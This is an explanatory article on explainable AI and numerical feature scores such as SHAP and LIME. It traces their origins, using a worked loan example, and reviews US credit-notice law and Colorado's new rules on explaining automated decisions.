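# Explainable AI and numerical explanation scores in machine learning

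## What are explainable AI and feature scores?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that develops methods for making the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a program whose rules come from patterns in past data instead of being written by a person. Such models help diagnose patients, judge loan applications and recommend jail sentences. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, attributes the demand for explanations to the high stakes of such decisions, laws that require reasons, and a desire for AI that people can trust.

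The field grew very fast from about 2015, though its roots are older, according to Christoph Molnar's introduction to the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. One worry behind it is that a model can do well for the wrong reason. Molnar mentions a classifier for telling wolves from dogs that relied on snow in the background of the photographs, which did not lower its accuracy in testing. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a program called "explainable AI". The agency defines explainable AI as a system that can explain its rationale to a human user, characterize its own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in the future (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, 2019). Much of what people use in practice is less ambitious and only gives each input a number, called a feature score, for how much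 that input contributed to the output.

### A loan model with three features

A classifier is a model that takes a record of a case and returns a class label, such as "approve" or "reject". Each entry in the record, such as an applicant's income or age, is a feature.

For example, a bank might use a classifier with three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a stable income, a clean payment record, and a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not). The classifier outputs 1 (approval) if the applicant has a stable income and at least one of the other two, and 0 (rejection) otherwise.

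| Stable income | Clean record | Guarantor | Output | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | Ana |
| no | no | yes | 0 | Ben |
| no | yes | no | 0 | |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | |
| yes | no | no | 0 | |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | |
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | |

All eight combinations are equally common, so the model approves three applicants in eight. Ana has none of the three things the bank looks for, and Ben has only a guarantor. The model rejects them both, and they ask why.

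Feature scores depend on how common each combination is, because they compare an applicant's features with something else, usually a set of other cases called the reference population. If the mix of applicants were different, Ben's features could get different scores, even though he and the model were the same.

Anyone who has the table can answer Ana and Ben without special methods, but a black-box model comes with no such table. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that are proprietary. Deep neural networks are typical of the complicated kind, since a single prediction can take millions of multiplications. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release, is proprietary. The bank's simple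 rule is also a black box to Ana and Ben while the bank keeps it secret, because they know only what they submitted and what result they got.

### One decision or the whole model

Ana wants to know about her own rejection, so she needs a local explanation, which explains one output. A bank supervisor would more likely want a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour as a whole.

An explanation can be good locally and poor globally. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) illustrates this with its own loan model. Income alone may explain one applicant's result, because anyone with the same income would very likely get the same decision at any age. But it may still explain the model poorly if outcomes depend on how features combine. The bank's model behaves the same way. Ana and Ben lack a stable income, and that determines their results whatever else is in their files.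 Having a stable income doesn't determine the result, though, because the model approves three of the four kinds of applicant who have one and rejects the kind with neither a clean record nor a guarantor.

### Explaining a model afterwards, or building one that people can read

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training by a method separate from the model. Many of these methods don't examine the model's internals. In *Methods Overview*, another chapter of the textbook, Molnar describes the steps they share: sample some data, change something in it, collect the model's outputs for the changed data, and aggregate the results. These steps work on any model that can be queried.

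Researchers disagree about how often anyone needs post-hoc explanations. Gunning and Aha see an inherent tension between performance and explainability, with the best-performing methods often the least explainable. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off must exist. On structured data (tables with meaningful columns), complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well once the data is carefully prepared. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors and predicts rearrest no better than a model with three rules about age and past crimes.

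A loan application is also structured data, so lenders have to take this objection seriously. The objection is weaker for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) notes that for many modern models of this kind, no design is known that is interpretable from the start, and post-hoc methods are often the only option. Interpretable models also face a financial obstacle. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if its customers could read the rule for themselves, and Rudin sees no way around this except through policy.

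### What a feature score is

A feature score is a number that measures how much one feature contributed to one output. A scoring method returns one score per feature, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe this as distributing credit or blame for the prediction among the inputs. Feature scores are also called attribution scores, explanation scores or feature importance, though the last term often refers to a feature's weight in the model as a whole. The best-known methods are SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using a formula from game theory, and LIME, which takes the scores from a simple model fitted to the black box's outputs near one case. A less familiar method, the responsibility score, rates a feature higher when fewer other changes are needed for it to flip the outcome.

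*Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (Bertossi, 2020) introduces feature scores with the example of a rejected loan. The client asks for an explanation, and the bank scores each value in the client's file. The higher the score, the more that value explains the rejection. The feature "age", with a value of five years, could get the highest score.

Features are easy to score in some models, such as linear ones. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products, so a feature's contribution is its product minus the average of that product over the data. Molnar points out that these contributions equal the scores the game-theoretic formula would give. The bank's rule has no coefficients. A guarantor makes no difference for an applicant without a stable income, but decides the outcome for one with a stable income and a bad payment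 record. Ben's guarantor could reasonably score zero, because the model would have rejected him with or without one. It could also reasonably score above zero, because with a guarantor he is one change away from approval, while Ana is two changes away. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every scoring method makes assumptions about such things as what it means for a feature to be absent and what the comparison should be.

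The word "contributed" can also mislead. Rudin stresses that an explanation in this field describes how a model works, not how the world works. A high score for income is not evidence that people with steady incomes repay their loans, and it does not necessarily predict what would happen if only the applicant's income changed. According to Sarpong and Commey, most scoring methods measure associations relative to a reference population and support causal conclusions only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

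*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists counterfactuals, rules and examples alongside scores as forms of explanation. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs, usually the smallest, would have changed the outcome, for example that Ben would have got the loan if he had had a stable income. A rule is an if-then statement whose conditions are enough, or almost always enough, for the outcome, such as "if an applicant has no stable income, they don't get the loan". An explanation by similar examples shows cases that resemble the one being explained, such as earlier applicants with Ana's profile whom the model also turned down.

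Feature scores seem to be the most widely used type of explanation among practitioners. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 70.6% reported using feature scores, more than any other class of method, and respondents named 16 different scoring techniques. Over half had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. The sample is small, and people who like explanations may have been more likely to respond. Academic interest has partly shifted to other methods. Of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, 18% dealt with feature scores or their image equivalent, while 31% dealt with ways of looking for human concepts inside a model.

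### Bertossi's remark

Explanations commonly take the form of a list of numbers. According to Bertossi's 2020 survey, which covers scores for database answers as well as for classifiers, researchers proposed the various explanation scores "motivated, at least to a large extent, by the trend towards explainable AI". The survey cites Molnar's textbook for this trend.

The 2020 wording suggests that explainable AI led to the creation of most of the scores, but Bertossi later changed it. The longer *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (Bertossi, 2021) places the scores only "in the context of explainable AI" and adds that some of them have a relatively older history. *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (Bertossi, 2023) keeps the older history but drops the mention of explainable AI from the sentence. The later versions are more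 compatible with the view that explainable AI adopted existing scores for a new purpose.

The 2020 paper ends by calling for fundamental research on what a good explanation is and what properties an explanation score should have. The answers depend a good deal on what people want the score to do.

### A correct description, a better decision, or understanding

A feature score might correctly describe what the model does, a quality usually called faithfulness. It might also help the person who sees it make a better decision, such as a loan officer who can overrule the model. Or it might help someone such as Ana understand how the bank's model treats people like her. Writers on the subject often switch between these goals, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

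Phillips and colleagues treat correctness and intelligibility as separate principles. If the bank told Ana that her postcode had counted against her, she would understand the explanation, but it would be false because the model has no postcode feature. They also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. Even a fully accurate explanation of the bank's rule would not show that Ben is a bad risk.

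DARPA's evaluation plan includes separate measures of the user's mental model, including whether the user can predict what the system will do, and the user's performance on a task. Gunning and Aha describe experiments that compare people working with explanations, without them, and with only partial ones. The separate measures make sense, since a loan officer may understand from the scores exactly why the model rejected Ben and still decide his case no better than before, perhaps because the information she needs is not in the file.

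Experimental evidence suggests that a more correct explanation does not always help people understand an AI better. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people charts of data over time. Highlights on each chart supposedly marked the stretches a simulated AI had used to classify it. The researchers had built the data and the classifier themselves, so they knew which stretches it actually used and could set the highlights' overlap with them at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant saw only one level of overlap. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision in 20 rounds without feedback.

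Participants made worse predictions when the highlights were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. Predictions were no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfectly correct highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some of those described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI had used. The highlights were artificial, made to look like the output of a scoring method, so the study did not test SHAP or LIME. It is still evidence against the assumption that making explanations more correct always improves understanding.

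Part of the difficulty may be the form of the score. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) distinguishes explanations of which attributes mattered from explanations of how the system used them. It puts statistics on the most important attributes in the first group, and decision trees and chains of logical rules in the second. Three correct numbers would show Ana which features counted and by how much. Those numbers alone would not show her that a clean record and a guarantor can replace each other, while nothing can replace a stable income.

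## Did the explainable AI movement create feature scores?

Bertossi remarked in 2020 that explainable AI largely motivated the various explanation scores. Whether that is right depends partly on when the scores appeared. Explainable AI took shape as a movement around 2015 and 2016, when DARPA was planning its program. The movement can't have led to the creation of scores that researchers were already using by then, though it may have made them more popular later.

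### Explanations without numbers

In the early 1970s researchers built MYCIN, a prototype expert system (a program that applies rules written by people) for diagnosing bloodstream infections. MYCIN could display which rules had contributed to a diagnosis. This was fairly easy because the program reached its conclusions by applying one readable rule after another, so a record of the steps could serve as the explanation. Gunning and Aha acknowledge the substantial work on early systems of this kind but say it did not meet users' needs, because a summary of a program's inner workings is not enough to explain it. The systems also handled real-world complexity poorly.

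Other researchers treated explanation as a problem in logic. Given a model of a circuit and an incorrect output, they looked for a smallest set of components whose failure would explain it. Bertossi (2023) works through such a circuit in *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that AI researchers studied explanation long before the "new wave" of explainable AI, and that the new methods build on the old ones or can at least be seen that way.

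A system like MYCIN would have given Ana a rule as its explanation, not a score for each feature. Neural networks learn from data and contain no written rules, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract rules from trained networks.

### Where the formulas came from

The oldest formula behind today's feature scores comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how cooperating players should divide their joint earnings. He stated some properties that a division should have and proved that only one formula has them all. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (Bertossi, Livshits and colleagues, 2024) mentions later uses, including sharing profits between internet providers, measuring how much genes matter for functions of the body, and identifying key members of terrorist networks.

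Scores for the inputs of prediction models were in use by 2001. That year, Breiman's *Random Forests* proposed one for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Breiman called a forest "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go", and wrote that some applications, such as the analysis of medical experiments, make it critical to understand how the variables interact to produce accurate predictions. His method shuffles the values of one feature among the cases and measures how much the error rate rises. In one example, a forest predicted the parties of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error rate, and a forest that used only that issue did about as well as one that used all 16.

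Breiman's scores describe a model as a whole. The bank could use them to find out how much its model's accuracy depends on income, but the scores would be the same for Ana, Ben and everybody else. Still, Breiman wanted to understand a model too complicated to read, as DARPA did fifteen years later. Biologists wanted this too. *Permutation importance* (2010), which offers a corrected version of this type of score, states that interpretability is as important as accuracy in the life sciences.

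Also in 2001, Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin applied Shapley's formula to linear regression, for cases where overlapping information in the inputs makes the coefficients hard to interpret. Later papers differ on what their scores explain. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) lists their work among methods that explain a model's loss, or error. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, describes it as a way to score the features behind a prediction. On either account, statisticians were using Shapley values to score a model's inputs sixteen years before SHAP.

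The responsibility score has a separate origin in the theory of causation. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility in 2004 to measure how strong a cause is when it may need other causes to make a difference. In 2010, Alexandra Meliou and colleagues applied it to databases to measure how responsible each record is for the answer to a query. Neither use involved explaining a machine-learning model.

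### Scores for a single prediction

In 2008, two groups of researchers published general methods for explaining single predictions. Both methods ignored one feature at a time and measured how much the prediction changed on average. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, showed how this can go wrong. In "1 OR 1", the answer is still 1 if either value is hidden, so each value seems irrelevant even though the answer depends on them.

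The bank's model has the same problem with an applicant who has a stable income, a clean record and a guarantor. She would still get the loan if the bank ignored either her clean record or her guarantor, so each feature would score zero, even though she would lose the loan if it ignored both.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko addressed this by considering every combination of known and unknown features, which gives the two values in the OR example equal scores. They had suggested this in 2009, but the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. In their 2010 paper, they proved that the resulting scores are Shapley values and added a sampling method that made them practical to estimate.

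Their reasons resemble those in papers on explainable AI written ten years later. They wrote that an explanation makes a prediction easier to understand and trust, and that doctors were reluctant to use machine-learning models even though the models often performed better. They also wanted one method for all models, so that a company's staff would not have to learn a new kind of explanation when the company switched to a better model of a different type. Their presentation also resembles that of later papers. Their first illustration concerns a passenger on the Titanic, to whom a simple model gives a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers overall. Being female raised her chance, travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly.

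Researchers also developed scores from the mathematics of neural networks. In 2010 Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Saliency maps, from 2013, applied this idea to images by marking the pixels to which a network's output was most sensitive. Layer-wise relevance propagation, introduced in 2015, passes the output back through the network's layers and divides it among the inputs.

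### What DARPA's program set out to do

DARPA formulated its program in 2015 and called for proposals in August 2016. The research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the program's software toolkit site. In its presentation to prospective bidders, DARPA described users who want to know why a system made a decision, why it didn't make a different one, when it succeeds or fails, when they can trust it, and how to correct its errors. A feature score mainly helps answer why. A loan officer can't use it to find out how often the bank's model is wrong about applicants like Ben.

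Eleven teams worked on explainable systems and a twelfth on the psychology of explanation, while the US Naval Research Laboratory handled the evaluation. The two test problems reflected military needs. In one, an intelligence analyst decides which of an algorithm's findings to pursue, and in the other, an operator directs autonomous vehicles.

Gunning and Aha describe three strategies that DARPA initially had in mind. Researchers could alter deep neural networks to learn more explainable features, train models that are interpretable from the start, or experiment with a black box and infer an approximate, explainable model from its behaviour. DARPA called the last strategy "model induction", and Gunning and Aha illustrate it with LIME. They say the strategies drew on promising research of the time, so LIME seems to have influenced the program rather than the other way round.

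Most of the results DARPA later chose to present were not feature scores. Turek, the program's manager, summarized them in *Explainable AI (XAI)* in 2021. One team used well-chosen example images to explain to radiologists how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. Another built a tool for finding backdoors that an attacker has planted in a classifier, and a third worked on self-driving software that takes advice from its users. The closest thing to a feature score was "guided zoom", which checks whether a classifier used the right parts of an image. It raised accuracy on photographs of birds from 82.3% to 85.0%.

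The program also funded user studies with about 12,700 participants, most of them online and unsupervised. One of the lessons Turek drew was that explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for the explanation to help. The psychology team was supposed to turn theories of explanation into a computational model but produced only descriptive models. The people who ran the program still regard it as a catalyst for research on explanation, both among DARPA's own teams and outside them. That is plausible given the program's size, though they are assessing their own work.

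### The reasons behind LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* in February 2016, six months before DARPA's call for proposals. Their stated motive was that people won't use a model or a prediction they don't trust, and that high accuracy in testing is not a good enough reason to trust one.

The main example from Ribeiro and colleagues is a classifier that sorts online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right 94% of the time on posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. On web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than guessing. A version trained on cleaned-up data scored lower in the original test, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing by test accuracy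 would have picked the worse model.

Molnar's example of the classifier that relied on snow to recognize wolves seems to come from the same paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is decent evidence that an explanation can expose a fault, at least to people with training, but the experiment didn't measure how often real models have faults like this one.

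Lundberg and Lee released the SHAP paper in May 2017, the month DARPA's program began. They start from the tension between accuracy and interpretability, which they say had become more pressing as more data made complex models more useful. They were also addressing a problem within the research, which had produced many scoring methods without making clear how they were related or when to prefer one over another. They showed that six of these methods, including LIME, produce explanations of the same mathematical form, and that within that form only Shapley values combine three desirable properties.

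Three of the six methods already used Shapley values, among them Lipovetsky and Conklin's and a later version of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's. In their earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), Lundberg and Lee openly present their work as an extension of Štrumbelj's method. They added the connection to methods like LIME, faster ways of estimating the scores, and a name. They also devised a way to compute Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression, but they report in a footnote that, while preparing the paper, they discovered an equivalent formulation in econometrics from 1988.

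Neither paper gives a law or DARPA's explainable AI program as a reason for the work. Their funding also suggests that the program was not the reason. Lundberg and Lee thank the US National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the American Cancer Society. Ribeiro and colleagues received some DARPA money, but it came through a semiconductor research program. They also had grants from the Office of Naval Research.

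The general mood may still have influenced the two papers, but a simpler explanation is that they and DARPA's program had a common cause. Machine-learning models had become much more accurate and much harder to understand, and people who wanted to use them were uneasy about it. DARPA, Lundberg and Lee, and Ribeiro and colleagues all describe some version of this.

### Why a number per feature caught on

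SHAP and LIME are appealing partly because, like many other post-hoc methods, they only have to query a model. Bertossi contrasts SHAP with a score for loan decisions that depends on the coefficients and internal outputs of one particular model. With SHAP or LIME, a bank can score the features of a model it bought from a company that keeps the workings secret. Ana can't do the same from home, because she would have to submit many altered applications and see the results.

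The same property lets the methods work with any model. MYCIN's explanations depended on its rules, so a different type of system would have needed a new kind of explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that an explanation method should treat every model as a black box, partly so that it will work on models nobody has invented yet. This was a sensible approach in 2016, when the leading type of model was changing quickly.

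Numbers can also be ranked, and a ranking can be limited to its top entries. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that seeing every weight does not make a model with hundreds of relevant features understandable. They suggest that laypeople may be most comfortable with a small number of weighted features, and in their experiments they showed people six or ten words at a time. A short ranking is easy to turn into the list of reasons that US lenders must give rejected applicants. Ana's list might begin with her lack of a stable income. Converting a decision tree or a logical proof into such a list would take more work, some of which would have to be redone for each type of model.

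Shapley values also make cases easier to compare. Štrumbelj and Kononenko note that the scores for one prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the one expected when no features are known. This puts the scores on a common scale across applicants and models.

Software probably mattered as much as any of this. Lundberg and Lee published code along with their paper, and LIME already had an open-source implementation. A data scientist could get scores for an existing model without studying game theory. This is consistent with the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which convenience was a common reason for picking a method.

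It is harder to say precisely how dominant SHAP and LIME became. Bertossi called SHAP "quite popular and influential" in 2020, and Bertossi and colleagues called it "highly popular" in 2024, but neither source gives a count. Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey figure covers feature scores of all kinds, not just these two. The growth of the field is easier to see. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) list nine recent surveys of explainable AI, four of them from 2018, so there was evidently enough material to survey only two years after LIME. They also find that most surveys concentrate on explaining a model's predictions, as feature scores do, and pay much less attention to the data or to the quality of the model.

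### How much of the claim is true

Bertossi's 2020 paper lists four scores right after the remark about explainable AI. The fourth, RESP, is a responsibility score for a classifier's features.

| Score | Older idea it uses | When researchers applied it this way |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of a database record | Degree of responsibility (2004) | 2010 |
| Shapley value of a database record | Shapley value (1953) | By 2020 |
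| SHAP | Shapley value (1953), used for single predictions from 2009 | 2017 |
| RESP | Degree of responsibility (2004) | By 2020 |

Three of the four scores appeared after 2015, so their dates support the remark more than the history of their formulas does. Explainable AI may well have motivated database researchers to try the Shapley value on their own problems, and it gave them a reason to apply responsibility scores to classifiers. But the mathematics already existed, and so did SHAP's application, since Štrumbelj and Kononenko had been using Shapley values to explain single predictions for years.

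If "the trend towards explainable AI" means any effort to understand opaque models, whatever people called it at the time, the remark would be true of the scores devised by Breiman and by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. But it would then mean little more than that people who devised explanation scores wanted explanations. It would still not cover Shapley, who was dividing the earnings of players, or Meliou and colleagues, who were explaining the answers to database queries.

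The movement had a clearer influence on what happened to the scores afterwards. It brought money into the field, although not to SHAP and apparently not to LIME. It also gave scattered work from statistics, medicine and database theory a common name and a much larger audience. Without the movement, a bank in 2020 could still have scored Ben's features with the method from 2010, but probably few banks would have heard of it.

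## What must lenders in the United States explain?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders in the United States to give rejected applicants reasons for the decision. The act bans discrimination in lending based on race, sex, age and several other traits. Congress added the requirement to give reasons in 1976, about forty years before DARPA's program, and a federal appeals court later called it perhaps the most significant of that year's amendments to the act.

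The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency mainly responsible for the act today. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) describes two main purposes of the requirement, citing court decisions and a 1976 Senate report. The requirement is meant to make lenders less likely to discriminate, because they know they must explain their decisions. It is also meant to give applicants the reasons, so they can work on their credit or point out wrong information the lender relied on.

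### The adverse action notice

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which implements the act. A lender must send a notice when it takes "adverse action", which includes rejecting an application, closing an account, refusing to raise a credit limit and making the terms of an existing account worse. The lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send the notice. In it, the lender can either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The rules for business borrowers are looser in some cases, and a lender can notify some of these borrowers orally.

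The reasons a lender gives must be specific, and they must be the principal reasons for its decision. Under Regulation B, a lender can't answer that it followed its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant's credit score was too low. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered and can't omit any factor that was a principal reason. The commentary requires no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

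A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived there too briefly. But it must name a factor even if the connection with repayment isn't obvious, as with the age of the applicant's car. The explanation is a bit like a list of feature scores without the numbers.

If a loan officer is involved, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. When a model passes an applicant and the officer then rejects her, the notice must give the factors the officer reviewed. When the model's score falls in a grey area and the officer rejects her, the notice must include reasons from both the model and the officer's review.

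Some lenders automatically reject applicants for a single factor, such as a bankruptcy, and must then name that factor. The bank's model effectively does this to applicants without a stable income. Ana and Ben might therefore get the same notice, with income as the only reason. This would help Ben, because a stable income is all he needs. Ana could find a steady job, apply again and be rejected again, because she has neither a clean record nor a guarantor. The bank could argue that lacking these wasn't a principal reason for the first rejection, because the model would have rejected her even with both.

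Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, explicitly requires a ranking of factors. If a lender rejects someone partly because of a credit report and uses a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the statute's definition, which says the factors are "listed in the order of their importance". The industry often calls these factors reason codes because scoring companies give each one a short code. The factors explain the credit score, not the lender's decision, so disclosing them doesn't satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

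### Choosing the reasons on a scorecard

A lender still has to identify the principal reasons. The traditional scoring system is a scorecard, which gives the applicant points for each factor, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. Guidance on credit scoring is older than the methods of explainable AI. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1995), an earlier revision of the commentary, covered the subject.

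The current commentary describes two acceptable methods. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and picks the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

Suppose a scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 105. An applicant gets 20 points for income, 15 for payment record and 30 for account age, a total of 65.

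| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 15 | 45 | 25 |
| Payment record | 15 | 40 | 25 | 38 | 23 |
| Account age | 30 | 32 | 2 | 31 | 1 |
| Total | 65 | 107 | 42 | 114 | 49 |

Her payment record comes first if the lender compares her with people who just passed, but her income comes first if it compares her with everyone. This is because people who just pass at this lender tend to have modest incomes and good payment records, so her low income stands out less among them.

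Both orders are valid. The first comparison shows what separates her from people who barely got a loan, which is probably more useful to someone who wants to qualify, while the second shows where she is weak compared with everyone who applies. Neither shows what would have been enough. She is 40 points short of the pass mark, and raising her payment record to the just-passing average would add only 25. She would also have to raise her income to that average, which would bring her to exactly 105.

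A lender that uses three factors could list them all, but if it uses thirty and the notice has room for four reasons, the choice of average could determine whether a factor appears.

The commentary also allows any other method that gives results substantially similar to either approved method. Since the two approved methods can disagree about the most important reason, lenders have a lot of discretion. The applicant would find it hard to object, because the lender doesn't have to show her the points or the averages. SHAP scores similarly depend on the reference population, and on a scorecard they equal these shortfalls with the sign reversed.

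### What complex models changed

On a scorecard, the points for one factor don't depend on the others. In the bank's model, how much a guarantor counts depends on income, so there are no fixed points for each factor to compare with an average. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of features this way.

Lenders also began to use information that applicants wouldn't expect to matter. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission accused the lender CompuCredit of limiting customers' credit lines based partly on where they spent money, such as pawn shops and night clubs.

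In its May 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify any. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and its failure to understand its own model is not a defence.

The September 2023 circular concerned the CFPB's sample form, which has a checklist of common reasons. According to the CFPB, a lender can't just tick the closest item if its real reason is something else. If an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable explanation, even if the lender thinks the profession matters because of what it pays. A lender that cuts a credit line because of what a customer bought could probably not just write "purchasing history". It would likely have to name the type of shop, the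 goods or some other detail.

The law firm Covington's *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) criticized the second circular for departing from existing law without public input. This objection is weak regarding the checklist, because Regulation B's own appendix already warned lenders against ticking the closest factor. It is stronger regarding the demand for details about purchases, because a lender could reasonably wonder why "purchasing history" isn't specific enough if "length of residence" is.

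### Do the circulars still stand?

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency cited a new policy of issuing guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It was also cutting back enforcement, in line with President Trump's directives to deregulate. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but does not seem to have reinstated either circular by late 2026. The web page for the 2023 circular now contains little more than the words "Content has been archived".

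Lenders must still give specific reasons, because the act and Regulation B require them. The circulars were statements of policy and couldn't create duties of their own. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, says in its entry on the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the CFPB doesn't question the analysis in any of the documents. That is slightly too strong, since the CFPB says in the notice that much of its guidance was inconsistent with the statutes. But it doesn't specifically criticize these two circulars.

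Other federal and state authorities can still enforce the law, but lenders now have less reason to expect the CFPB to pursue them over a vague notice. The CFPB also has no current statement on how the rules apply to machine learning.

### Do lenders use SHAP to pick reasons?

Using SHAP would be convenient for lenders, but little public evidence shows how many do. In a footnote to the 2022 circular, the CFPB wrote that some lenders "may rely upon various post-hoc explanation methods", but it didn't name any or estimate how common they were. The small survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues can't show what lenders do either.

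According to the same footnote, post-hoc explanations approximate the model, and a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. The bank could check the scores for its three-feature model against all eight combinations of features, but a lender whose model has hundreds of features would have too many combinations to check.

It is also unclear how the commentary's test of similar results would apply. Both approved methods start from an applicant's points for each factor. A complex model doesn't assign such points, so the lender has no approved ranking to compare with SHAP's. The lender could fit a scorecard to the model's outputs and compare SHAP's ranking with that, but both would be approximations.

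### Colorado and California

Colorado will soon require explanations for many decisions besides lending. It passed a broad AI law in 2024, but a federal lawsuit, repeated delays and failed attempts to amend it followed, according to the National Law Review. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about loans, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services.

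Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, the company must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also tell the person how to find out the tool's name, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used. The company can withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so.

People can also ask the company to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, though only as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the main factors behind the tool's output. The right to correction doesn't cover predictions or scores, so Ben could use it to correct a false entry about his income but not the model's prediction about him.

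The statute doesn't list the reasons for a decision among the things a company must disclose. It left the details to the state's attorney general, whose August 2026 draft rules added the reasons to the required disclosures. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), the draft called for specific principal reasons and did not accept a generic reference to "internal standards or policies", a phrase Regulation B also rejects. The law firm Ogletree Deakins noted that a company would not comply if it couldn't explain those reasons accurately. The CFPB took a similar position in 2022 but has since withdrawn it.

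The state revised the draft in October, so the wording on reasons may have changed before it adopted the final rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported the adoption on December 2. The final rules apply to decisions about existing loans as well as new ones and specify when a company can refuse a request for human review.

A lender doesn't need to send a separate notice for Colorado if its federal notice also meets the state's requirements. An ordinary federal notice might not, because federal law doesn't require lenders to describe the role of an automated tool. The lender can add a brief statement that it used such a tool, with instructions for getting more information and exercising the new rights.

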